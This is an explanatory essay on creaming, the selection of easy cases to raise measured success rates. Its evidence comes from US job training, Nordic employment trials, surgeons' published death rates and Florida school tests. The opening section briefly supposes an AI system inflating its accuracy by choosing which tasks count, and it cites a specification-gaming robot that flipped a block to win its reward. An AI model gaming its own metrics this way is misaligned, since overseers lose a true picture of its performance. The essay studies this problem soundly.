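# Creaming under performance targets and its use as an analogy for AI systems

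## What creaming is and how it raises a score

Creaming, also known as cream skimming, means choosing cases that are likely to succeed anyway, so that a measured success rate rises. Without getting any better at the work, a surgeon can lower his patients' death rate by turning away the sickest, and a job centre can raise its placement rate by taking only people with a recent work record. Most research on creaming concerns public services, but the same arithmetic applies to an AI system whose developer judges it by the share of tasks it gets right, as long as the system or the developer has some say over which tasks count.

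In *The Tyranny of Metrics*, the historian Jerry Muller (2018) lists creaming among the ways people game a target. By his definition, it happens when "practitioners find simpler targets or prefer clients with less challenging circumstances", and so exclude the cases where success is harder.

The idea is much older than Muller's book. In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky published *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, a study of officials who deal with the public face to face. *How to Segment Social Services*, by Eide, quotes at length a passage in which Lipsky wrote that officials with more clients than they can handle often "skim off the top" those who look most likely to succeed by the agency's own criteria. He expected them to do this even where the rules promised every client an equal chance. Scholars still define the practice in nearly his words, as *Cream‐skimming at the frontline*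 (2022) does. But Lipsky's explanation begins with scarcity rather than with rewards, as Muller's does. An office with too many applicants has to turn some away whether or not it has a target, so a caseload full of easy clients isn't enough to show that a target caused it.

### Creaming among the ways of gaming a target

Muller lists three other forms of gaming besides creaming. People can lower the standard, as when a college raises its graduation rate by making it easier to pass, or an airline improves its punctuality by lengthening its scheduled flight times. They can omit or distort data, as police forces do when they record felonies as misdemeanours or don't record reported crimes at all. They can also cheat outright. After the No Child Left Behind Act, an American law of the early 2000s, raised the stakes of school tests, teachers and principals in many cities altered pupils' answers.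 Muller warns that these categories overlap in practice, as one of his own examples of creaming shows.

Muller's main example is surgery. In *Bodies*, a British television drama by a former hospital doctor, a surgeon operates on a patient with several serious conditions and the patient dies. A rival then advises the surgeon to avoid any case that might test his ability. In an essay about his book for the website Rorotoko, Muller calls this a classic strategy of creaming and says many studies have found that real surgeons do the same when their ratings or pay depend on success rates. The patients they refuse may die without an operation, and those deaths do not count against anyone's score.

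In the other example, which Stefan Collini quotes in his review for the London Review of Books, Muller reports that schools in Texas and Florida raised their average results by reclassifying weaker pupils as disabled, "thus removing them from the assessment pool". Muller calls this creaming too, but it fits his description of omission at least as well, since omission includes classifying cases so that they are left out of the figures.

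Creaming keeps hard cases out of the pool, the set of cases used to calculate a score, by never taking them on. Omission removes weak cases or bad results from the pool after someone has taken the cases on. The score may rise by the same amount either way, but a patient the surgeon refuses goes without the operation, while a reclassified pupil is still at the school.

A rule that counts everyone can remove the incentive to leave out weak cases. In 1862 the British politician Robert Lowe proposed to pay schools by results. An inspector would examine every pupil once a year, and the school would lose a small sum for each one who failed or, as Muller notes, was absent. An absent pupil therefore cost the school as much as a failing one, so it had nothing to gain by keeping a weak child at home that day. Matthew Arnold, a critic and school inspector, objected that schools for the poor would lose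 money because many of their pupils would be absent or would fail. Later agencies tried to meet that kind of objection with risk adjustment, which uses recorded characteristics to correct a score for the difficulty of the cases.

All these tricks exploit a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the real goal. Citation counts, for example, are a proxy for a paper's scientific impact. Goodhart's law, named after a British economist, is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target. Muller pairs it with a law that the American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated in 1975: the more weight people put on a social indicator when making decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. Muller himself claims that "anything that can be measured and rewarded will be gamed". Campbell's claim is safer because it is only about degrees of pressure. *Performance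 Management of U.S. Job Training Programs* (Barnow and Smith, 2004) describes a Texas training centre whose staff tended to favour applicants with poor prospects, although the targets gave them reason to do the opposite.

In an article adapted from the book, Muller (2018) distinguishes measurement used for diagnosis from measurement used for reward and punishment, and he does not object to measurement as such. A police department that uses crime reports to decide where to send its cars is using them for diagnosis. If it promotes officers according to the crime rate in their district, some of them will stop recording crimes. Surgeons can likewise learn from comparing their results, but once the results affect their reputation and income, some refuse complicated cases.

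Muller's favourable example, recounted in Collini's review, is an American project to reduce infections from central lines, the catheters that doctors insert into a large vein. A checklist of five procedures cut infection rates drastically, and hospitals used the published figures to improve further. Publishing figures therefore does not seem to cause gaming by itself. Muller argues that the project succeeded because it appealed to doctors' professional pride and did not threaten them with penalties.

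Muller's book is a good source for the kinds of gaming but a poor one for how often each occurs or how much harm it does. Muller calls his case studies suggestive rather than definitive. Collini adds that specialists in performance measurement would probably give a more positive account and may find the examples chosen to grab attention.

Creaming belongs to a wider family of behaviour that AI researchers call specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define this in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, the designers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Creaming differs from this example because it requires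 some choice among tasks, while the robot had only one task and found a bad way of doing it.

### The arithmetic

The formula behind creaming needs one idea from the economics of training programmes. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, distinguish the result a person has after taking part in a programme, Y₁, from the result the same person would have had without it, Y₀. The difference, Y₁ − Y₀, is the gain. Averaged over everyone a centre serves, this gives:

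**average result of those served = average result they would have had without the service + average gain**

A centre's score is the outcome its clients would have had on their own plus the gain from its service. The centre can raise its score by increasing the gain, which is what its funders want. It can also raise it by creaming, which means serving people who would have done well on their own and may not increase the gain at all.

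Suppose a job centre has 100 applicants and room for 50. Half the applicants are easy cases: 70% of them would find work alone, and 75% with the centre's help. The other half are hard cases, of whom 20% would find work alone and 40% with help. If the centre serves the easy group, its score is 75%, but it has added only 2.5 jobs, because 35 of those 50 people would have found work anyway. If it serves the hard group, its score is 40% and it has added 10 jobs. (The half jobs are averages over many such groups.)

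The easy group starts 50 points ahead and ends 35 points ahead, because the centre raises its score by 15 points less than the other group's. Anyone who reads the score as a measure of the centre's work will wrongly conclude that the centre helps the easy group more.

If, among the same applicants, 90% of the easy group and 25% of the hard group found work with help, the easy group would again give the higher score, but helping them would now also add more jobs. If help instead raised everyone's chances by 10 percentage points, the choice of group would make no difference to the number of jobs.

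| Version | Group served | Find work alone | Find work with help (the score) | Jobs added | Jobs among all 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases gain more | Easy | 70% | 75% | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| Hard cases gain more | Hard | 20% | 40% | 10 | 55 |
| Easy cases gain more | Easy | 70% | 90% | 10 | 55 |
| Easy cases gain more | Hard | 20% | 25% | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| Equal gains | Easy | 70% | 80% | 5 | 50 |
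| Equal gains | Hard | 20% | 30% | 5 | 50 |

Creaming does harm in the first version, good in the second and neither in the third. The easy group scores higher in all three, so nobody could tell from the scores alone which version they were in.

Omission also raises the score, but it does not reduce the number of jobs the centre adds. Suppose the centre in the first version serves 25 easy and 25 hard cases. On average 28.75 of them find work, a score of 57.5%, and the centre has added 6.25 jobs. If it replaces the hard cases with easy ones, the score rises to 75% and the added jobs fall to 2.5. If it keeps the mixed group but strikes ten unsuccessful clients from its records, the score rises to about 72% and the added jobs stay at 6.25. Striking the clients misleads the centre's funders, but it does not take help away from anyone.

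### When creaming does harm

Whether creaming does harm depends on who gains most from the programme. Heckman and colleagues point out that if the people who would have done well without a programme also gain most from it, creaming makes the programme more efficient, and if everyone gains the same at the same cost, creaming does no harm. In the American training programme they studied, they found that creaming had little effect on efficiency in either direction.

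They also noticed that earlier writers had been vague about what creaming selects for. It could mean picking people with a high Y₀, who would succeed anyway, or people with a high Y₁, who will succeed if they get help. A centre judged by its score has reason to select on Y₁. It should prefer an applicant whose chances of success are 30% alone and 80% with help to one whose chances are 70% and 75%. That is also the right choice, because the first applicant gains more from the help. So a target based on results does not always discourage centres from choosing the people who need help.

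In practice, staff have to guess how applicants will do. Heckman and colleagues point out that a centre may know something about an applicant's past earnings, but that all the available studies suggest gains are difficult to forecast. Officials often have no direct information even about who will meet the agency's criteria, and *Cream‐skimming at the frontline* argues that they judge by a client's "administrative literacy", roughly the ability to handle official information. A good work history or a well-completed form is probably a better sign of how someone would manage alone than of how much a course would help. Staff who select on signs like these will tend to pick people with a high Y₀, even if they mean to pick those who will do well with help.

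Stephen Eide, writing for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, responds to Muller by name and defends creaming as a feature of a well-designed system. He argues that moderately needy people also have a claim to help, and that helping them often takes as much effort as helping the neediest. He also thinks the freedom to choose clients attracts capable people to social services. Because money is limited and many programmes for people in deep trouble fail, he finds it understandable that providers prioritise the cases most likely to succeed.

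That last step is weak as it stands, because the applicants most likely to succeed are not necessarily the ones who gain most from help. In the first version of the job centre example, the applicants with the best chances are the ones help benefits least.

Eide describes pupils from poor neighbourhoods who are already proficient and on course for a state university, but who could reach the most selective colleges with the right teaching. If he is right, these pupils would gain a lot, but a score that counted only the share of pupils reaching proficiency would not show it, because they would pass either way. His plan also depends on someone else teaching the remaining pupils. He expects ordinary district schools to do this, and to do it better once they can concentrate on those pupils. He also argues from fairness that hard-working families deserve schools built around their needs, and this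 argument does not depend on the size of the gain.

Paying agencies for gains instead of results would discourage creaming, but gains are hard to measure because nobody observes Y₀, the outcome without the service, for a person who has received it. To estimate Y₀, an agency needs a comparison group of similar people who went without the service. Barnow and Smith explain that agencies rarely build one into a system of targets because experiments are slow and expensive and the statistical substitutes are controversial. Managers also need feedback within months, while the goal is usually a benefit that lasts for years. So governments that want long-run gains have generally paid for short-run results, which they can get from their own records.

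## Job training under performance standards, from 1982

The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 created the main federal training programme for poor Americans, which ran until the Workforce Investment Act replaced it at the end of the 1990s. About 620 local centres, each with a monopoly in its area, offered classroom courses, subsidised jobs at private firms and help with job searches. Fewer than 5% of the people who qualified took part in any one year, which left a lot of room for selection.

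### How the Act rewarded centres

Congress wanted training to go to people "who can benefit from, and are most in need of" it, and it named increases in employment and earnings as the basic measures of success. The Department of Labor instead measured trainees' jobs and wages after the program, which was easier. Barnow and Smith explain that officials treated these results as the increase because they believed, incorrectly, that virtually all trainees were out of work when they joined.

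The original standards for adults were the share of trainees with a job when they left the programme, their average wage, the cost of each placement, and the share of welfare recipients with a job. In 1988 the department added measures of jobs and earnings 13 weeks after trainees left, and in 1990 it dropped the measures taken on the day they left.

A centre that met its targets could receive as much as 20 to 30% on top of its regular budget, according to Heckman and colleagues. Staff could not keep any of this money as a bonus, but the centre could spend it more freely than its regular budget. Centres had an incentive to cream because they earned the same credit for a trainee who would have found a job without the course as for one who found a job only because of it.

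### How much creaming there was

Elizabeth Dole, then Secretary of Labor, praised the programme because 68% of those who finished training got jobs. Critics replied that the centres had picked people who were easy to place. *Reality or Illusion* (Anderson, Burkhauser and Raymond, 1992) estimated how much of the placement rate came from this selection. It compared 9,109 adults who enrolled in Tennessee in 1987 with 1,335 eligible adults from a population survey. People who had not finished high school made up 73% of the eligible group but only 36% of the trainees. If the centres had chosen trainees at random from everyone eligible, the estimated placement rate would have fallen from 69.4% to 56.7%. In the version published in 1993, the fall was from 70.7% to 61.6%.

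Not all of that gap was due to creaming by staff. More than a third of it arose because 62% of eligible people lived in cities, where placement was harder, but only 24% of trainees did. That difference reflects how many training places each area had, not caseworkers' decisions. Centres also enrolled a disproportionate number of mothers on welfare, who were hard to place. Many eligible people never applied, often because they already had a steady, badly paid job, so comparing trainees with everyone eligible mixes the centres' choices with people's own decisions about whether to apply.

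To isolate the effect of incentives, a researcher needs them to vary without changing who applies. *The Impact of Performance Incentives on Providing Job Training to the Poor* (Cragg, 1993) used differences between states. Each state wrote its own award rules, and some made centres pass more standards than others. The paper compared young people in a national survey who had worked 10% of the time since leaving school with those who had worked 60%. In states with low unemployment and weak incentives, the less experienced group was 2.8 times as likely to enrol as the more experienced group. Where incentives were strong, the ratio was 2.3. In states that let centres appeal for extra allowances when they narrowly missed a target, the ratio was higher under stronger incentives, at 3.3 compared with 2.9.

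This is the right design, but the estimated effect of the number of standards on the selection of experienced people is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The effect of the allowances is clearer, but Cragg found similar selection in the same states before the Act.

Cragg also found that experienced trainees' earnings rose less, which would make creaming wasteful. He found that earnings rose more in states with strong incentives, though chance could explain that difference. He compared earnings before and after training, but people tend to enter training just after their earnings have dropped, so some of the rise would probably have happened anyway.

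Caseworkers may also have preferences of their own. Heckman, Smith and Taber (1996), in *What Do Bureaucrats Do?*, studied everyone who applied over two years to the Texas centre mentioned earlier, in Corpus Christi. They predicted each applicant's earnings after training and lifetime gain from it, then looked at which made acceptance more likely. Staff only weakly favoured people with large predicted gains, but they did favour people with low predicted earnings. The incentive may still have had an effect, since without it staff might have favoured these applicants even more.

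It was also only one centre. *Performance Standards and the Potential to Improve Government Performance* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) describes a case study by Heinrich of a centre in Illinois where front-line staff did cream. That centre wrote performance targets into its contracts with training providers, and set them higher than the targets it had to meet itself.

Heckman and Smith (2011), in *Do the Determinants of Program Participation Data Provide Evidence of Cream Skimming?*, asked how much of the selection staff could have caused at all. They split the chance of taking part into steps:

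**chance of taking part = chance of being eligible × chance of knowing about the programme, if eligible × chance of applying, if aware × chance of acceptance, if applying × chance of enrolling, if accepted**

Legislators decided who was eligible, and staff had little influence over who had heard of the programme, so differences at those two steps are weak evidence of creaming. People with fewer than ten years of schooling, for example, often did not know the programme existed. But among applicants whom a centre had already accepted, those who were black, poorer, without a high school diploma or without recent work were less likely to enrol. Centres had most reason to be selective at this step, because only enrolled people counted towards the targets. Heckman and Smith call the evidence suggestive because some applicants may have dropped out on their own while waiting for a course to start.

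### What creaming cost

The best evidence on whether this did harm comes from an experiment at 16 of the more than 600 centres. Staff accepted applicants as usual, and a lottery then gave some of them access to the programme and shut the others out for 18 months.

Even an experiment shows only a group's average gain, not each person's. To estimate individual gains, Heckman and colleagues ranked the people in the trained and untrained groups by earnings and assumed that training does not change anyone's rank. A woman at the 30th percentile with training, for example, would also have been at the 30th percentile without it. The gain at each rank is then the difference in earnings between the two groups at that rank.

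The bottom fifth of women earned nothing over the 18 months in either group. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) report in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* that the gain from training was nearly constant, at about $800, from the 20th percentile to the 90th, and rose only in the top tenth. The pattern for men was similar but less regular. So a centre that replaced a woman at the 30th percentile with one at the 80th would have raised its score but barely changed the total gain.

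They also compared gains between groups that a caseworker could recognise, which needs no assumption about ranks. Women on welfare gained about $3,600 over 30 months, while other women lost about $900. Welfare recipients were harder to place, so creaming among women would have been somewhat wasteful. Among men it would have helped, because those who already had a job when they applied gained most. Only 5 of the 32 comparisons showed differences larger than chance would easily produce. In 2011 the same researchers concluded that creaming did little to reduce efficiency and might have raised it slightly.

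I would put it a little more weakly, as they partly do themselves: the experiment found no clear cost. 

Their samples were too small to rule out a substantial one. The centre's staff had already accepted everyone in the lottery, so the results provide no direct evidence about the people staff had turned away.

Heckman and colleagues also used the experiment to check the targets themselves. They sorted the participants into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as race, age, schooling and training centre, and compared each group's short-run results that counted towards the targets with its gain over 18 and 30 months. Of the 32 relationships they estimated, 20 were negative. Among women, each extra dollar of hourly wage at the end of the programme went with an earnings gain about $580 smaller over the 18 months after the lottery, a period that includes the training itself. One possible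 reason for a negative relationship is that training leads some people to study further, which temporarily lowers their earnings.

But only one of the 32 relationships was statistically significant at the 5% level, about what chance alone would produce, and no measure explained more than an eighth of the variation in gains. It is safer to conclude that the short-run results were almost unrelated to the gains than that better results reliably went with smaller gains.

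Creaming did little harm because the target was such a poor measure of gains. If a high score has nothing to do with a large gain, a centre that picks people for their likely score will end up with people whose gains are about average, so the selection neither helps nor hurts. This is close to the equal-gains version of the job centre example. The government's loss was that it paid awards for results that did not show whether the training had worked.

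These findings leave open whether creaming was fair. If the total gain is much the same whoever gets the place, creaming still determines who benefits, and people with worse prospects go without. Heckman and colleagues therefore say that the case against creaming has to rest on equity. Their results also suggest that a centre could have favoured needier applicants with little loss in the total gain. The exception is people who would have had no earnings with or without the programme, for whom it seems to have done nothing. Heckman and colleagues add that even the "cream" was poor, since nearly everyone had to be poor to qualify, and that dozens of other programmes existed, some perhaps better suited to the hardest cases.

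Barnow and Smith sound more critical. They write in their introduction that performance systems succeeded in "inducing cream skimming". But they conclude more mildly that the evidence of creaming is modest and does not show that the federal standards caused it. They agree that creaming had little effect on efficiency. Smith worked on both papers, which differ mostly in emphasis.

Barnow and Smith have much stronger evidence of another trick, omission. Some centres helped people look for work without enrolling them, and enrolled only those who found a job. Others kept unsuccessful trainees on the books so that their failure would not yet count. With omission, staff don't have to predict who will succeed. It took help away from nobody in the earlier example, but here it sometimes did. Centres changed the length of some people's training to suit the reporting year, and Barnow and Smith cite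 estimates that this reduced the gains from training by a surprisingly large amount.

### What adjusted targets could not correct

Because centres faced different conditions, the Department of Labor offered the states a statistical model that lowered a centre's target if local unemployment was high or if many of its trainees had characteristics that made them hard to place. Hospitals later applied the same idea to death rates among surgeons' patients.

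The model could use only what centres recorded. It could not distinguish between two people without a high school diploma if one was much keener to work, but a caseworker who had met them both could pick the keener one. Anderson and colleagues found no sign of selection on such unrecorded traits in Tennessee, but their data allowed only a weak test.

Even a perfect adjustment would not have given centres a reason to look for the people who gain most, though it would have removed their reason to avoid hard cases. And because the model compared centres with one another, it could not show whether the average centre was helping anyone.

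Still, the adjustment probably did some good, judging by what happened without it. Under the Workforce Investment Act, officials negotiated targets instead of calculating them. A brief federal survey of states in the Chicago region then found that registrations had fallen by half, and saw signs that local offices were choosing whom to register by their chance of success. The new programme's slow start may have caused some of the fall.

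Britain's Work Programme for the long-term unemployed adjusted payments instead of targets. It sorted claimants into nine groups by the benefit they had been receiving, and paid providers different amounts for a job in each group. People within one group could still differ a great deal. *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes* (Carter and Whitworth, 2015) reports that creaming remained common, along with "parking", which means giving very little help to clients who are unlikely to earn the provider a payment.

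### Paying providers by results

The cleanest recent test is a Norwegian trial reported in *Performance Pay for Private Program Providers and Impact on Participants* (Hernæs, 2025). A lottery sent 4,898 unemployed people either to providers paid by the hour or to providers who earned 80% of their fee only if the client found a job and kept it. After 12 months the two groups had almost the same employment and earnings, and the trial was precise enough to rule out an employment difference of more than one percentage point. Hernæs also found no sign that any type of client did better or worse under performance pay, which counts against widespread parking.

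The trial provides less evidence about creaming, because the lottery chose the clients and the providers could not. Hernæs cites a Dutch study of providers with more freedom, in which a move to full payment by results raised job placement among people who were easy to employ and also led to some creaming.

Sweden had similarly disappointing results on a larger scale. Stockholm University's *Lisa Laun rewarded for study on independent actors in labor market policy* reports that, in a trial with data on about 240,000 people, support from independent providers cost more than the regular service but did not raise incomes or lasting employment, and the payment incentives did not work as intended. The government has since told the national employment agency to change the service in light of the results, according to Arbetsförmedlingen's *Ökad kostnadseffektivitet i matchningstjänsterna* (2026).

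Finland paid for the gain itself, which the American centres' funders had thought impractical. Pesola, Sarvimäki and Virkola (2025), in *Randomization as an Incentive Device*, describe a contract under which a private fund found work for unemployed immigrants. The fund interviewed applicants and proposed candidates, and a lottery then sent about 2,600 of them to the fund and about 1,000 to the public employment service. The fund received half of the difference between the two groups in taxes paid and unemployment benefits drawn over three years. Picking promising candidates earned the fund nothing by itself, because the lottery put equally promising people in the comparison group.

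People sent to the fund earned 15% more over the three years. The contract may not explain the whole difference, because the fund also offered a different service, with short language courses for particular occupations and quick placement with employers. The gains were much larger for highly educated immigrants. Pesola and colleagues think the fund had more reason to invest in them because their potential earnings were higher. A contract like this removes the reward for choosing people who would have succeeded anyway, but it still gives the provider a reason to favour people whose gains are worth the most money.

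## Surgeons' report cards and school tests, from 1990

The job training experiment could not show what happened to applicants whom staff turned away. Researchers can follow heart patients whom surgeons refuse, because those patients still appear in hospital records. The evidence on creaming is therefore better in heart surgery, although studies disagree about how common it is and how much harm it does.

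### How surgeons' scores worked

In a heart bypass, a surgeon takes a blood vessel from another part of the patient's body and uses it to carry blood round a blocked artery. In 1989 New York State began working to reduce deaths from the operation. On 5 December 1990 *The New York Times* printed the death rate of every hospital in the state that performed bypasses (Zhang, 2011, *Are Two Report Cards Better than One?*). Officials had not planned to name individual surgeons, but the newspaper *Newsday* sued for the figures and published them a year later. The state itself published surgeons' rates from 1992, and Pennsylvania followed in November of that year with rates for hospitals and surgeons.

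Both states used risk adjustment. A statistical model predicts each patient's chance of dying from recorded characteristics, such as age and other illnesses. The sum of these predictions is the number of deaths to expect among a surgeon's patients, and the published rate compares it with the actual number:

**risk-adjusted death rate = (actual deaths ÷ expected deaths) × state average death rate**

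This adjustment has the same gap as the one for job centres, as Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) point out in *Is More Information Better?* The database may record that a patient has diabetes but not how severe it is. Suppose the model gives each of two diabetics a 5% risk of death, but the surgeon can tell that the true risks are 3% and 7%. If he operates only on patients like the first, his adjusted rate will be 40% below the state average, though he is no better than his colleagues.

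The small number of operations per surgeon adds to the problem. New York listed surgeons who had done at least 200 bypasses in three years. At the average death rate of 3%, a surgeon with 200 operations should expect six deaths, but luck alone could easily produce anything from two to eleven, a rate of 1% to 5.5%. Dranove and colleagues point out that an unlucky run of deaths can ruin a surgeon's reputation, while an equally lucky run improves it much less. Results are also harder to predict for very sick patients, so a cautious surgeon may avoid these patients even if the model is right on average.

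Less skilled surgeons have a further reason to avoid sicker patients. If skill matters most in difficult cases, a mediocre surgeon who treats only fairly healthy patients will look almost as good as the best surgeons.

### Comparing patients surgeons chose with patients they could not

If the death rate among bypass patients falls, surgeons may have improved or they may have chosen healthier patients. Most bypass operations are planned, which gives a surgeon time to refuse a patient. To tell the two explanations apart, Dranove and colleagues also studied all elderly people who went to hospital with a heart attack. Surgeons could not select this group, because a heart attack is an emergency and patients generally stay at the hospital where they first arrive.

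The data came from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, and covered about 1.8 million heart attack patients and nearly a million bypass patients between 1987 and 1994. The paper compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states over the same years. It used patients' hospital costs and days in hospital during the previous year as a measure of how ill they had been.

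After the report cards came out, the prior illness of bypass patients fell by 3.7% to 5.3% relative to other states, depending on the measure and the assumed date the cards took effect. Prior illness did not fall in the same way among heart attack patients. The population at risk had not become healthier, so the fall must have come from a change in who got the operation.

The average bypass patient could have become healthier mainly because surgeons operated on more healthy people, not because they refused sicker ones. The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.60 to 0.91 percentage points, on a base of 13.1%. The whole increase was among healthier patients, meaning those who had not been in hospital the year before. In the main estimates, sicker patients were about as likely to have a bypass as before. But with only three nearby states for comparison, the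 bypass rate among sicker patients fell by about one percentage point, which does look like refusal.

Sicker patients also had fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor opens a blocked artery from the inside, usually with a small balloon. The rate fell by 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points on a base of 8.8%. Doctors protecting their scores would not easily explain this drop alone, because neither state yet published death rates for angioplasty. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals had become more cautious about all invasive treatment of very sick people.

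Compared with the trend among healthier patients, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points among sicker patients, on a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points, on a base of 5.5%. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because the higher mortality among sicker patients was statistically significant in only one of the two main specifications. Healthier patients benefited slightly from the extra operations, and hospital spending rose for both groups. The paper concludes that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in their first few years.

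So selection seems to have done more harm in heart surgery than in job training, where the harm was small. In the terms of the job centre example, the sickest patients were hard cases who had a lot to gain. But prior hospital use is a crude measure of illness, since about 70% of the heart attack patients had not been in hospital the year before.

Doctors' own accounts fit the figures. *Do Bad Report Cards Have Consequences?*, by Wang, Hockenberry and colleagues (2010), cites a survey of Pennsylvania doctors published in 1996. In it, 63% of heart surgeons said they were less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of cardiologists said it was harder to find surgeons for such patients. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, by Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), reports that surgeons in New York were asked to compare a high-risk bypass patient with an equally risky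 patient who had a torn aorta, a condition for which the state did not publish results. Two-thirds said they would be less likely to operate on the bypass patient.

### Whether care also improved

Earlier studies had found that New York's report cards had succeeded. In 1994 Hannan and colleagues reported that the state's risk-adjusted death rate after bypass surgery had fallen from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. In 1998 Peterson and colleagues estimated that the cards had cut deaths within 30 days by 0.7 percentage points.

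Both studies counted only people who had the operation. When Dranove and colleagues applied their method to bypass patients alone, they too found an apparent improvement, with deaths within a year falling by about one percentage point. The report cards look good when the analysis covers only the patients whom surgeons accepted, but bad when it covers everyone who had a heart attack.

Still, some of the improvement was probably real. Zhang describes a New York hospital where the best surgeon was so busy with planned operations that two colleagues with little training in adult heart surgery handled most of the urgent cases. After the report cards, the hospital hired someone to take over some of the planned operations and asked those two to stop doing bypasses.

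The report cards may also have sent more of the sickest patients to the best hospitals. Dranove and colleagues found that the heart attack patients within each hospital became more alike, and that teaching hospitals took on sicker ones. Wang and colleagues criticize the study for inferring better matching without using the hospitals' actual ratings. In Pennsylvania between 1998 and 2005, they found that poorly rated surgeons lost healthy and sick patients alike, which is good for patients in general but doesn't steer the sickest towards the best surgeons.

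The effect of report cards may also depend on whether they rate hospitals or individual surgeons. A hospital with a published death rate has reason to give its riskiest patients to its best surgeon, but that surgeon has reason to object if the state also publishes a rate for each surgeon. Zhang found this pattern in Manhattan and Brooklyn, where hospitals competed hardest. Sick patients there became more likely to get the better surgeons after the state published hospital report cards, and the surgeon report cards then weakened this effect. Zhang found no overall effect across the state.

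### Leaving the riskiest patients out of the score

New York began publishing death rates for angioplasty in 1996, and several other states followed. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Should PCI Outcomes Be Publically Reported?* (2016), 37.7% of heart attack patients in states that published results had an angioplasty, compared with 42.7% elsewhere. The rate in Massachusetts was no different from that in non-publishing states before it started publishing in 2005, but was lower afterwards.

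Waldo and colleagues studied these states and found that, where results were public, patients who had an angioplasty were less likely to die in hospital and patients who did not have one were more likely to. Creaming could produce both differences without causing any deaths, by moving the sickest patients from the angioplasty group to the other. More worryingly, deaths were also higher among all heart attack patients taken together.

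If doctors avoid the riskiest patients to protect their scores, the state can exclude those patients from the scores. In 2006 New York stopped counting patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts suddenly cannot pump enough blood. McCabe and colleagues found that doctors there then became 28% more likely to perform angioplasty on patients in shock after a heart attack, compared with 9% in states that did not publish results. They also found that deaths among these patients fell faster in New York.

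New York's rule change looks less successful when the state is compared with Michigan, which had no public reporting. Bangalore, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York*, matched similar patients in the two states. New York's angioplasty rate for shock patients rose from 31.1% before the change to 40.7% after 2008. Michigan's rose from 41.2% to 57.8% without any rule change, so New York fell further behind.

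In 2010, New York stopped counting some patients with cardiac arrest and coma, but this exclusion seems to have had no effect. *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York* (Strom, McCabe and Waldo, 2017) found that heart attack patients with cardiac arrest were 21% less likely to get an angioplasty in New York than in other states before the change, and still 18% less likely afterwards. Doctors may not have trusted the exclusion, or New York's caution may have had other causes. Excluding patients also prevents anyone outside the hospital from seeing from the score how well it treats its sickest patients.

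### England's different result

England began to publish death rates for named bowel cancer surgeons in June 2013. Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of public reporting of surgeons' outcomes on patient selection*, studied all 111,431 patients in a national audit over four years, whether or not they had an operation. If surgeons had begun to avoid risky patients, the share who had major surgery should have fallen, but it was 63.3% before publication and 63.2% after. The predicted death rate of patients who had planned surgery stayed at 2.7%, while their actual death rate within 90 days fell from 2.8% to 2.1%, faster than the existing trend.

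Surgeons also did not seem to be relabelling planned operations as emergencies, which did not count towards their scores. Emergencies made up 15.5% of major operations before and 15.6% after. The share of planned-surgery patients whose cancer had spread did fall, from 9.6% to 7.2%, as expected if surgeons were creaming. But the audit changed how it recorded this in 2013, and the records became less complete.

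This is the best evidence against the view that published death rates always lead to creaming. It compares one country before and after publication, so something else may have caused the fall in deaths, but a rise in refusals would have been hard to miss. Excluding emergencies from the published rates may help explain the result. About 15% of emergency patients died within 90 days, and surgeons could operate on them without risk to their published rate.

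*Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) describes a study of more than 120,000 angioplasty patients in London that also found fewer deaths after doctors' results were published. It found no sign of selection, and the patients had become older and sicker. But the study covered only people who had the procedure, so it provides little evidence about anyone whom doctors turned away. Kelham and colleagues suggest that doctors in the National Health Service feel less pressure from published figures than American doctors, who may have to compete for patients. In a survey they cite, almost two-thirds of the responding angioplasty specialists in New York and Massachusetts said they had avoided the procedure at least twice because a bad result might hurt their figures.

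Reviews of this literature are more favourable to public reporting than the studies of creaming would suggest. Prang, Maritz and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance*, found moderate evidence that it improves results across many kinds of care, though they treated most of the work on heart surgery and angioplasty separately. Leivaditis and colleagues report modest improvements in heart and chest surgery, and call the avoidance of high-risk patients the most consistently documented side effect. These conclusions are compatible, because published figures can push hospitals to improve while giving surgeons a reason to turn some patients away. A study that follows only treated patients will detect the improvement but miss any harm to those turned away.

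### Suspensions during Florida's tests

A school may be able to keep a weak pupil at home on the day of a test, though it usually cannot refuse the pupil the way a surgeon can refuse a patient. Florida introduced a new state test in 1997 and began to publish schools' results in 1998. In *Testing, Crime and Punishment*, Figlio (2005) asked whether schools used suspensions to change who took the test.

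Schools may punish weak pupils more because those pupils behave worse, so Figlio compared pupils suspended over the same incident. He found 41,803 incidents in which a school suspended exactly two pupils and both had test scores from the previous year. The punishments differed in nearly 60% of two-pupil incidents. He checked whether the pupil whose earlier scores predicted a result below the basic standard got the longer suspension, and whether this depended on the time of year.

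Weaker pupils got longer suspensions all year. During the testing period, which Figlio defined as the test dates and the week before them, the gap grew by about 0.6 days in the grades whose results counted for the school, compared with the other grades. That is a large change, given that the average suspension lasted two days. The pattern did not appear in 1996–97, when pupils took the test but the state did not publish the results.

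Weaker pupils in the tested grades were not getting into trouble more often when a test was coming. They were 2.60 times as likely as other pupils to be suspended during the testing period and 2.57 times as likely during the rest of the year. Figlio could not see who had started a fight or how serious it was, but it would be strange if weaker pupils became more to blame only at test time, only in the tested grades and only once the results were public.

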